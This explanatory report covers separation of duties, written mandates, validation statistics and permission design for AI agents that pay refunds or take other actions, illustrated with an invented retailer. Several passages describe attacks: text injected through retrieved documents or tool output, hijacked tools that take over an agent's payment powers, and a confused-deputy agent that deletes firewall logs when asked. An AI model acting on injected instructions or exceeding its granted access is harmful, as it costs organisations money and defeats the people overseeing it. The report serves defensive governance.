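# Separation of duties and independent verification when AI systems move from recommendation to automated action

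## What separating duties means when an AI system can act

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. Bookkeepers and banks used it to guard against fraud and honest error long before they had computers. It now matters for artificial intelligence because of agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out steps through software tools to reach a goal. When a system only makes recommendations, someone can intervene before anything happens, but an agent that sends a payment has already moved the money by the time anyone looks. An agent also often does alone the work that an office used to divide among several people.

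### Makers and checkers

In an office that pays suppliers, for example, one employee, the maker, enters the payee, amount and account for a payment. Another, the checker, compares the entry with the invoice and releases the money. In *Why Dual Approval Matters*, an article on the website of the bank Citi, Kayhan (2024) gives the ordinary reason for this arrangement, which is that people eventually make mistakes, however clever or well trained they are.

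Separation of duties covers the whole chain of work around a transaction, whereas dual control requires two people to act on the transaction itself. Baker Boyer, a bank in Washington State, describes separation of duties to customers as keeping any one person from having access to every critical function of the business. In one familiar kind of fraud, an employee who can add suppliers to the books, enter their invoices and reconcile the bank statement invents a company, bills for work it never did and hides the evidence. Requiring a second signature on the payment does little to stop this, because the paperwork looks in order. Giving someone else control of the supplier list prevents it, or at least forces the employee to find an accomplice.

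Least privilege, a narrower idea, means that each person and program gets only the access the job requires. For example, the clerk who enters supplier payments cannot open the payroll. This limits the damage one party can do, but it does not require a second party to check the work.

Independent verification is a check by a party that did not produce the work, using evidence the producer does not control. The requirement about evidence is the easier one to forget. A checker who reads only the producer's summary of an invoice will approve whatever the producer misread or made up, whereas phoning the warehouse to ask whether the goods arrived gives the checker evidence from another source.

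### The rule in computing

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for mechanisms that protect stored data, including least privilege and separation of privilege. Separation of privilege means that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs only one. Once the lock is shut, different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. It presents the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful review.

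Their glossary also contains a definition that matters for agents. A principal is the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and is therefore the unit of accountability. If two duties belong to the same principal, the computer cannot separate them.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought in the bookkeeper's version in 1987. Military security policy, they argued, centred on keeping secrets, while a business mostly needs its records to be right. Businesses get there by letting staff change data only through fixed procedures, and by giving the parts of a procedure to different people. In a purchase, for instance, one employee approves the order, another records the arrival of the goods, and payment waits for both. Their basic rule was that anyone who may create or certify such a procedure may not execute it. The programmer who vouches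 for the payment software does not get to pay anyone with it, so changing how the firm's money moves takes at least two people. The paper drew a quick response. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a three-day meeting that October, which four professional and government bodies sponsored in reply to it. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency.)

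Separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from which organisations choose their safeguards. Under AC-5, an organisation identifies and documents which duties must go to different people, then sets access to its systems to match. According to the accompanying discussion, the aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so two people who conspire can still get through. The discussion also says that staff who administer access should not administer audit, and that conflicting duties can span several systems, so a review of one application at a time may miss them. The catalogue dates from 2020, and a minor release in August 2025 left the text of AC-5 unchanged.

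AC-5 fits agents imperfectly. It refers to individuals and roles, whereas AC-6, the control on least privilege, explicitly includes "processes acting on behalf of users", such as agents. The catalogue therefore gives organisations clear instructions to limit an agent's access but little guidance on which duties one agent may combine. NIST's control overlays for agents are still unfinished.

### From recommending to acting

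From here on, the example is an invented retailer. Its refund agent handles 4,000 requests a day and may pay up to $200 on each. On a normal day it pays out $240,000, an average of $60 per request. The retailer can give the agent any of four levels of autonomy.

| Step | What the agent does with a request | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Proposes a decision and gives reasons | Decides, and makes the payment |
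| Act after approval | Prepares the payment, then waits | Approves or rejects each payment |
| Act and report | Pays, then notifies a person | Reads the notice and tries to undo mistakes |
| Act alone | Pays and closes the case | Steps in only on exceptions or complaints |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea machines. In the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts, at level seven it acts and then must inform the human, and at level ten it acts and ignores the human.

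A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show which functions are automated. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four, each of which can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. For a refund, these are fetching the order record, comparing it with the returns policy, choosing between refund and refusal, and sending the money. A recommending system may already do the first three with little human help. The retailer turns it into an acting system by automating only the fourth, and the AI model may stay the same. In *AI-GRACE*, a method for deciding whether to deploy an agent, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) argue that tests of the model alone cannot justify deploying either a read-only assistant or an agent that can change records, because both can use the same language model.

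*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Levels on different scales are not equivalent. At level 2 in *AI-GRACE*, a person must approve every consequential external action. At level 4 in *Levels of Autonomy*, the user is also called an "approver", but the agent asks only in specified risky situations and otherwise carries on. An organisation that writes "human approval" into a policy should specify which it means, since for the refund agent the difference could be thousands of payments a day made without approval.

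The problem changes when an AI system moves from giving advice to taking action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil in which, at the third of five levels, "failures become actions rather than advice". How bad such a failure is depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The paper contrasts an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where the old version remains, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. A refund falls between the two, because the retailer can ask for its money back but will not always get it, and asking takes labour and loses some goodwill. The paper notes that a flawed recommendation can also degrade the decision of the person who reads it, but that person at least has the chance to refuse it.

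*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that agents on enterprise platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise already often start on a trigger like a new email and run without human involvement during the task. Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

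### How one agent merges several jobs

Before the retailer introduced the agent, several people handled each refund. A returns clerk logged the parcel, someone in customer service read the complaint and applied the policy, and someone in finance released the money. An accountant later matched payments against returned stock. Even if nobody thought of this as a security arrangement, it meant that an employee would notice the missing parcel when a refund involved an item that never came back.

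The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, picks the outcome, calls the payment tool and writes the case note, all in seconds and typically under one account. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, one principal has replaced four. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, describes an agent that pays a refund and closes the case to everyone's satisfaction. Finance later finds that the purchase fell outside the refund window and the customer never returned the item.

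The agent's reliance on a single reading of the evidence is a bigger problem than its speed. In the old routine, each person worked partly from different evidence. If the agent takes a customer's claim to have posted the parcel as proof that it arrived, the decision, the payment and the case note will all rest on that mistake, so an auditor who compares the note with the payment will find no discrepancy.

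Someone can also cause the misreading deliberately. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, note that text in a retrieved document or a tool's output can corrupt a language model's planning without any visible change to the model. They conclude that the controls have to sit below the planner, between the proposed action and its lasting effect, and their design gives planning, enforcement, execution and record-keeping separate authority. In their prototype, the extra checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task. That figure comes from an early version on a single machine, and Rhodes and Kang work for a company involved in the technology, but it suggests that computing time will seldom be the reason to keep these jobs combined.

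Splitting the software into more components does not by itself separate duties. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two designs for an agent that transfers money, both with the same number of functional components. In one, a single party controls everything that matters, including the agent, the policy service, the credentials and the rights to update or recover them, so it can make a transfer happen on its own. In the other, a different party controls the final boundary, the posting of the transfer and the rule for accepting it. A component diagram might look much the same for both. So a refund agent, a "reviewer" agent and a policy filter still count as one party if one team can reconfigure all three.

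Some checks will move from people to software. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) sensibly proposes that an automated check should keep the human check's institutional source, accountable owner, path for exceptions and evidence. For example, a database query can replace a finance clerk's check of the returns log, but someone still has to be accountable for the query, and it has to read a log that the refund agent cannot edit.

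### Four duties and who holds them

An organisation that lets an agent act has four duties to hand out, and it does best to hand them to different parties.

An authorising owner must grant the AI system its authority to act. This named person answers for the grant and records it in a written mandate that states the purpose, permitted actions, limits, owner and expiry. At the retailer, the owner might be the head of customer service. Without a named owner, according to ITWeb, the technology team may assume that the business approved the agent's behaviour, while the business assumes that the technology prevents anything inappropriate, so both can do their own jobs properly without anyone deciding what the agent may do.

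An agent with a written mandate still needs access to systems, and the access approver decides which data, tools and accounts it can use. At the retailer, the approver is probably the team that manages staff permissions. The head of customer service wants refunds to go out quickly, and so has good reason to ask for broad access. The permissions team has no refund targets to meet, and can ask why an agent that pays refunds needs to edit the returns log.

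The validator checks whether the evidence supports the authority requested. The agent's developers will already have test results, probably good ones, because they chose the tests. The validator picks other cases and reports to someone other than the developers. This is close to Clark and Wilson's rule, except that the system being certified now makes its own choices each time it runs.

Finally, the consequence owner weighs the combined effect of all the agent's actions and can stop them. At the retailer, this could be a finance director who sees the daily total and can halt payments.

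Fulfilling one duty does not fulfill another. Cuneo and colleagues similarly argue that deployment requires demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others. An agent can pass every test and have exactly the right access even though nobody has decided that the retailer wants it to pay refunds.

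Of the four duties, weighing the total is the one an organisation most easily overlooks, because every refund can obey the rules while the sum goes wrong. Suppose the agent starts to settle more borderline claims in the customer's favour, and the average per request rises from $60 to $75. Each payment is under $200 and is supported by a clause of the returns policy, so a checker who opened any one case would approve it. But the retailer is now paying $300,000 a day instead of $240,000, and after 30 days it has paid $1.8 million more than usual. The limit on each refund offers little protection, since 4,000 payments of $200 come to $800,000 a day without breaking it. Permitted actions can add up to harm in several ways, all of them visible only in the total, so Cuneo and colleagues want the decision to authorise an agent to cover the sequence of its actions and the aggregate exposure as well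 as the individual permissions.

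## Deciding when a system may act instead of recommend

An agent that has recommended refunds well for three months still has no permission to pay anyone. Chandra's *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority* gives the similar example of a system that can negotiate a discount but has no authority to change a contract. The retailer can require a request, a signature, a written mandate and an end date, so that the agent gets permission only when someone decides to grant it.

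### Who asks and who grants

The team that runs the agent requests authority for it to act. For example, a team that wants its agent to pay refunds instead of proposing them describes which refunds the agent would pay and attaches its test results. The validator reports on whether the results support the request. The head of customer service, as authorising owner, reads the request and the report, then grants the authority, narrows it or refuses it.

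Nobody can delegate more authority than they have. If the head of customer service may approve refunds only up to $200, someone more senior must approve an agent that pays $500. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, similarly recommends that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own, and that the organisation should record what they delegate.

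US government agencies have long used a procedure of this kind for computer systems. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a senior "authorising official" decides whether a system may operate. The system's owner assembles a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and a plan for fixing known weaknesses. A separate assessor writes the reports, and the authorising official determines how independent that assessor must be. The official then signs a decision, with conditions and usually a termination date, and by signing accepts the remaining risk. The official's representative may do nearly all the preparatory work but may not make the decision or sign it.

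The assessor reports on a system's weaknesses, but the authorising official decides whether it may operate, whatever the assessor finds. Authorising officials typically control the system's budget or run the operations that depend on it, so they have a stake in the system and are also accountable for the harm it does. By the same reasoning, the head of customer service can be responsible for the refund agent's mandate despite wanting refunds to go out quickly, provided that someone else reports on the evidence.

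Recent guidance on agents is less exact about who must sign off. Singapore's IMDA launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In the May 2026 version, IMDA makes "key decision makers", from board members to department leaders, responsible for defining what agents may be used for and what data they may access. It says that organisations should decide whether the risk left after safeguards is tolerable, but does not specify which role should make that decision. Its sample division of work also assigns pre-deployment testing to the product team that builds the agent.

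*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in June 2026, offers financial institutions a menu of non-binding practices. It says it is essential to keep testing, evaluation, risk management and audit separate from development teams. Under these practices, the board and senior management set the limits within which everyone else grants authority, and these limits can include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Under such a ban, a department head could not authorise an agent to make those decisions, however good its test results.

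One of IMDA's case studies comes closer to naming an authorising owner. At PwC Singapore, which built agents to draft internal reports, a "use case owner" confirms that the application serves a legitimate business need, and this owner remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls and access rights, and a third team builds and monitors the software. Because the system only drafts text for people to review, the arrangement has not yet been tested on the harder case of an agent that makes payments.

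### What the mandate contains

The FSB issued its final guidance in October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, the board dropped a line from the draft about treating agents as "synthetic employees" and instead advised firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A job description can be loose because a new employee fills the gaps with common sense and asks a colleague when unsure, but a mandate for an agent has to state much more, as in this one for the refund agent.

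| Part | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle refund requests under the published returns policy |
| Permitted actions | Read orders and the returns log, pay refunds to the card that made the purchase, close cases |
| Limits | $200 per refund, only after the warehouse has scanned the parcel, within a daily total |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Expiry | 90 days, or sooner if the model, instructions, tools or returns policy change |
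| Return to recommending | Any serious error, an expired mandate, or no owner in post |

Choosing which actions to permit deserves the most care. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent now handles 60% of requests by itself. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer's approval. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

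Sorting by type of action is sensible, but Dayos's placement of access requests looks doubtful. It puts them with password resets in the automatic group, on the grounds that every action there is reversible. A company can withdraw access that it should not have given, but it cannot recover what someone copied in the meantime. The user who filed the request also confirms the agent's proposed solution, with no engineer involved, so the only human check on a request to see restricted files would come from the person who wants to see them. A reviewer audits a sample of cases every two weeks, but someone may have copied the files by then.

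A mandate can be much narrower than the retailer's. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each monthly run. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, set at total base salaries plus a margin. Because the credential covers one cycle, excessive authority cannot carry over into the next month. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, but the idea needs no special hardware. The retailer could make its head of customer service renew the refund agent's daily total every month.

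For agents that move money, the FSB's consultation report suggests requiring human or dual approval above a certain value. It also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that an agent may prepare a payment but a person carries it out. The report also describes banks that "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and record its permitted scope in a central inventory. This helps when several departments reuse one agent, since permission to pay refunds on shoes should not carry over to the department that handles insurance claims.

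A mandate should end before its expiry date if the agent's configuration changes, because test results for the old configuration may be weak evidence about the new one. According to the final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' actions and capabilities can change, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". When a mandate ends, the agent should go back to recommending until someone signs a new one, since an expiry date doesn't limit the agent's authority if it keeps acting by default.

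### Shadow mode and its arithmetic

Before granting the agent authority to act, the retailer can run it in shadow mode, where it works on live requests and records what it would do while staff make the real decisions and payments. The retailer should define a serious error before the test begins, for example as paying more than $100 to a customer who has no right to it or refusing a valid claim for more than $100.

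If reviewers check 3,000 shadow-mode cases and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. If the agent makes serious errors at rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 3,000 cases, the bound is 0.1%. The agent will handle 4,000 requests a day, so the test cannot rule out an average of four serious errors a day.

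Four a day is an upper limit, and the agent may do much better. But the test is also easy to pass by luck. An agent that makes two serious errors a day, a rate of 0.05%, has about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one. If its developers respond to each failure with a fix that changes nothing and then retest, they have about a 72% chance of a clean run within five attempts. The owner should therefore ask how many tests the team ran, as well as the result of the last one.

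A longer clean run supports a stronger claim:

| Average rate the retailer wants to rule out | Clean cases needed | Traffic this represents |
|---|---|---|
| More than four serious errors a day | 3,000 | 18 hours |
| More than one a day | 12,000 | 3 days |
| More than one a week | 84,000 | 3 weeks |
| More than one in 30 days | 360,000 | 90 days |
| More than one a year | 4.38 million | 3 years |

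The clean run has to last three times as long as the period in question. Only cases that someone has checked count towards it, and checking 84,000 cases at two minutes each takes 2,800 hours. A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n. With one such error in 3,000 cases, the retailer could rule out only rates above roughly six serious errors a day.

All of this assumes that future requests will resemble the sample. A type of request that occurs once in 3,000 cases, perhaps a business returning part of a bulk order, has a 37% chance of not appearing in the test. Once in use, the agent will receive more than one such request a day. Conditions also change, so a test in October is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the first week of January, when people return presents without a receipt.

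Other problems stay hidden in shadow mode because the agent is not yet acting. Customers cannot discover which stories persuade it to pay. Once it controls the money, a person who finds such a story can use it again and tell others. The test also makes no payments, so it would not reveal that an agent pays twice when the payment system is slow to respond. If reviewers look for errors only where the agent and staff disagree, they will miss every mistake that both make. The average refund could also rise gradually from $60 to $75 without producing any serious errors by the retailer's definition.

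For these reasons the retailer should follow shadow mode with a small live trial before giving the agent full authority. The FSB's consultation report describes staged approvals of this kind, with supervised experiments and then a pilot before deployment. If the first mandate covers 5% of requests and refunds of up to $20, the agent can pay out at most $4,000 a day, whatever its error rate. The cap limits the retailer's losses from cases the test missed, and the trial shows how customers behave when the agent really pays.

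### Taking the authority back

The product chief of the software company Basware writes in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that almost every deployment plan describes how an agent's authority will grow, but very few describe how it will shrink. An agent whose accuracy falls should return to a lower level of authority, even if someone approved the higher one six months earlier. The claim about deployment plans is a vendor's impression, not a survey result, but the omission is easy to understand because people write these plans when they are hopeful about the system.

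The FSB's consultation report proposes that firms define triggers for moving between forms of human oversight, based on performance measures or users' requests. The retailer's triggers might include a confirmed serious error, a jump in successful complaints, or a change of model by the supplier. Demotion should be easier than promotion. The owner needs fresh evidence and a validator's report to promote the agent, but the owner, the validator or the consequence owner should each be able to demote it alone and immediately, because a mistaken demotion causes some delay and overtime, whereas a late one may cost the retailer money it never recovers.

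Demotion also depends on having people to do the work. At one minute per request, deciding 4,000 refunds takes about 67 hours a day, or nine clerks on eight-hour shifts. If the retailer has dismissed those clerks, the head of customer service will hesitate to return the agent to recommending, even with written power to do so, because thousands of customers would be left waiting. Before promoting the agent, the owner should therefore decide who would handle refunds the next morning if it had to stop.

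### Authority that moves without a decision

An agent can also gain authority while its mandate stays the same. Suppose the refund agent may only prepare payments, which nine clerks approve or reject. The retailer is pleased with the results and moves seven of the clerks to other work, leaving the other two about 14 seconds for each request. That isn't enough time to open the order, check the returns log and think about the customer's account, so they approve what the agent proposes. In practice, the agent now decides, although the head of customer service never signed a mandate allowing it to.

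GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, describes authority moving into the model's behaviour, where it can sit "implicitly and unobserved". The company's founder has a patent pending on a proposed remedy, which is a reason to be cautious about the remedy but not the diagnosis. Another paper in the same submission adds that a person who approves by reflex, or lacks the time or context to judge, does not count as an independent authority.

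IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to review them. A low rejection rate or very short reviews may mean the reviewers are rubber-stamping. But a very good agent would also have a low rejection rate, so the retailer needs a separate estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If a careful review of a random sample shows that 2% of its proposals are bad, the clerks should be rejecting about 80 a day. If they reject only five, they are missing nearly all the bad ones, and the owner has to give them more time or openly accept that the agent is acting alone.

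In one important case, European law has already treated a nominal recommendation as a decision. SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The company outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information that lenders used to make their own decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If only the lender made the decision, SCHUFA's scoring fell outside that rule.

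The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also said that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

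SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but this apparently strong separation of duties made no difference because the lender mostly followed SCHUFA's score. The ruling leaves national courts to judge how strongly a lender relied on a score, and a decision about a $60 refund may not affect anyone significantly enough to fall under the rule. An agent that labels customers as fraudsters and recommends closing their accounts would come closer to falling under it, and a clerk's click to approve the recommendation would not by itself exempt the retailer.

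### Robodebt and MiDAS

The retailer lost its check gradually as staff moved to other jobs, but the Australian government removed one deliberately. People on welfare benefits reported their income every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual figures from the tax office. When the two differed, a compliance officer used to investigate, and could ask an employer for payslips, before deciding whether the person owed money. From 2015, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department left it to recipients to explain the difference. If they did not, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

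Averaging annual income across fortnights gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows income in every fortnight of unemployment and a debt for benefits the person was entitled to. A compliance officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake immediately.

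When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2023, a Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so better AI would not have fixed it. Part of the failure lay in how the scheme was approved. The Royal Commission found that officials in another department had advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. The minister nevertheless took the proposal to Cabinet without that caveat, and Cabinet approved it without seeing the most important objection. Under NIST's procedure, the assessor's findings are part of the package that the authorising official must consider.

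Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud. From October 2013, its system, MiDAS, looked for discrepancies in claims and sent the claimants questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer used. If a claimant failed to reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee examining the case. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, and in 2017 it published the results of a review of its decisions from 2013 to 2015.

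| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 of the automatic findings had put their error rate at 93%. By either figure, most of the people MiDAS accused automatically had not committed fraud. In total, the agency had wrongly accused people in about 44,000 cases.

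Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate, but the table does not prove that the employees made the difference. The agency did not assign cases at random, and those that reached an employee may have been stronger from the start. The 44% is alarming either way, because employees still let through thousands of false accusations in cases that began with the system's suspicion. Returning an agent to recommending will not help much if the person who takes over sees only what the agent saw. At the retailer, the clerk who takes over the decision also needs the warehouse's record of the parcel, enough time to read it, and a manager who does not object when the clerk says no.

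## Approving what the system can access

After the head of customer service signs the refund agent's mandate, the permissions team still has to create an account for the agent and grant it permissions. If those permissions allow more than the mandate does, the agent can exceed its authority by mistake or because someone has tricked it.

Granting authority and approving access also require different knowledge. The head of customer service knows when a refund is fair but may not know, as the permissions team does, that the payment software bundles permission to send a refund with permission to change where the money goes.

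*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses a scenario to show what can happen when nobody takes the access decision seriously. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

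### An identity and a list of permissions

The permissions team should first give the agent its own identity, an account that belongs to no person or other program and has its own cryptographic key to prove which agent is calling. The agencies recommend keeping a registry that links each agent to its authorised roles and denying access to any agent or key not listed in it. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* would add the agent's purpose and a named human owner.

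Many organisations skip this step. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes people sharing their passwords with agents, and developers giving agents long-lived API keys, strings of characters that let one program use another's services. An API key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who copies it from a configuration file can use it. If three of the retailer's agents share a key, the log cannot show which one paid a refund, and the permissions team cannot cut off one agent without cutting off all three.

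Next, the team turns the actions in the mandate into a list of permissions. Each permission should be as narrow as the software allows, so "refund up to $200 to the card that made the purchase" is much better than "make payments". If the payment software offers only the broad permission, the retailer can put a small program in front of it that rejects any request outside the limits.

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. This is difficult for an agent told to fix whatever is wrong with a server. It is easier for the refund agent, because the returns policy largely determines its steps. If the permissions team cannot list the access an agent needs, the agent's mandate is probably too vague.

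### The conflict matrix

Permissions that are each sensible alone can be dangerous in combination, so the team checks the list of permissions against a conflict matrix, a table of those that no single identity may hold together. The retailer's matrix covers five permissions, including changing bank details, which affects customers who need a refund sent to a bank account because their original card has closed.

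| | Read orders | Issue refunds | Change bank details | Edit refund policy | Edit logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read orders** | – | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Conflict |
| **Issue refunds** | | – | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| **Change bank details** | | | – | Conflict | Conflict |
| **Edit refund policy** | | | | – | Conflict |
| **Edit logs** | | | | | – |

Seven of the ten pairs conflict. An identity that can issue refunds and change bank details can send refunds to itself. One that can issue refunds and edit the refund policy can extend the refund window, pay an old claim and change the window back.

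The conflict between permission to edit bank details and permission to change policy is less obvious, because neither moves any money. But someone with both could allow refunds to any account on file and then enter their own account number in customers' records. Whoever paid the refunds would be following the rules. A clerk might wonder why 30 customers had the same account number, but an agent may not check for that unless it is designed to.

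Permission to edit logs conflicts with every other permission, including reading orders, because a person with both could look up a customer's purchases and erase the record of the lookup. The refund agent has to add entries to its case notes, so the software must have separate permissions for adding entries and changing existing ones.

The refund agent needs only the first two permissions, which it may hold together. If its developers later ask for permission to update bank details, so it can help customers with closed cards, the permissions team can cite the matrix as a reason to refuse. A separate agent or a clerk could update the details instead.

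A system with 200 permissions has 19,900 pairs to test, so it makes sense to begin with the permissions that move money, change rules or alter records. The team also has to count what people can do indirectly. An engineer who can rewrite the refund agent's instructions can in effect issue refunds, even without that permission on their own account, so that engineer should not be able to edit the logs either.

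### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, no identity ever holds both permissions in a conflicting pair. The retailer should use it for every conflict in the matrix, since nobody's ordinary job requires those combinations.

Under dynamic separation, an identity may hold both permissions but may not use both on the same case. This suits teams whose members swap roles. For example, any of the retailer's clerks could prepare or approve refunds above $200, but none could approve a refund they had prepared. Static separation would require the retailer to divide the clerks permanently into two groups, which is awkward when half of one group is ill. But dynamic separation is harder to enforce, because the software has to check who has already worked on each case.

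Agents make that lookup less reliable. If the retailer starts a new copy of the refund agent, with a new identity, for every request, a second copy could review the first copy's refusal when a customer appeals. A rule that compared only their identities would allow this, even though both copies have the same model and instructions and would probably make the same mistake. The rule should treat all copies working under one mandate as the same party.

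The software has to check an agent's permissions each time the agent uses them, because an agent can gain a permission, use it and finish in seconds. A quarterly search for conflicts in employees' access may catch a dishonest clerk before the losses grow large, but even a nightly scan would find an agent's conflict only after the money had gone. If the permissions team withdrew the refund agent's access but the payment software refreshed its list of permissions only once an hour, the agent could pay another 167 refunds, worth about $10,000, before the withdrawal took effect.

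In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on access decisions that the system made at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the old decisions to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that a central service check identity and permission for each request.

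*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* compared three designs on 36 simulated attacks, such as changing a payment's recipient, exceeding the permitted amount or using an expired mandate. The design with no independent check let all 36 through. The second design, which checked common rules before passing the transaction on, let 20 through. The third checked the exact transaction independently, verified the result again at execution, and let none through. All three accepted the eight legitimate transactions.

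The attacks were fixed test cases run without a language model, so the zero mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. The 20 failures of the early check are more informative. That design did not protect against a transaction that changed after the check or a policy that had gone out of date.

### Expiry and review

Access should end no later than the mandate does, so the permissions team sets the refund agent's access to lapse on the date its mandate expires.

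The credentials that the agent presents to other systems should last for much less time, perhaps a few minutes. NIST points out that many kinds of credential work for any person or program that obtains a copy. A thief who copies a five-minute credential has little time to use it, but a permanent key works until someone notices the theft. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials only when the agent needs them.

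Between renewals, the permissions team should compare what the mandate requires with what the agent can do and what it has done. The team can remove any permission the mandate does not require. It should probably also remove any permission the agent has not used in 90 days, unless that permission exists for something rare like a product recall. The agencies also recommend comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running, which might reveal an agent whose account still works months after its project ended.

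### Borrowed and delegated authority

Suppose a customer-service supervisor wants an agent to help with difficult cases and logs it in under her own account. The agent can now do everything she can, including things unrelated to those cases, such as approving overtime. The log will show her name beside every action it takes, whether or not she knew about it.

An agent that acts on a user's behalf is safer if it keeps its own identity. The system then allows only the actions that both the user and the agent have permission to take, and it records both identities. If the user can read orders, issue refunds and approve overtime, but the agent can only read orders and issue refunds, the agent cannot approve overtime on the user's behalf.

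This rule also helps with what security engineers call the confused deputy, a program with extensive access that acts for someone who has little. In the agencies' example, a company gives an agent broad power to change files so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. If the system had also checked the insider's permissions, it would have refused to delete the logs.

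The retailer cannot apply the same rule to its customers, because none of them has permission to issue refunds. The refund agent acts for the retailer when it deals with a customer, and only the agent's own narrow permissions limit what a persuasive customer can get from it.

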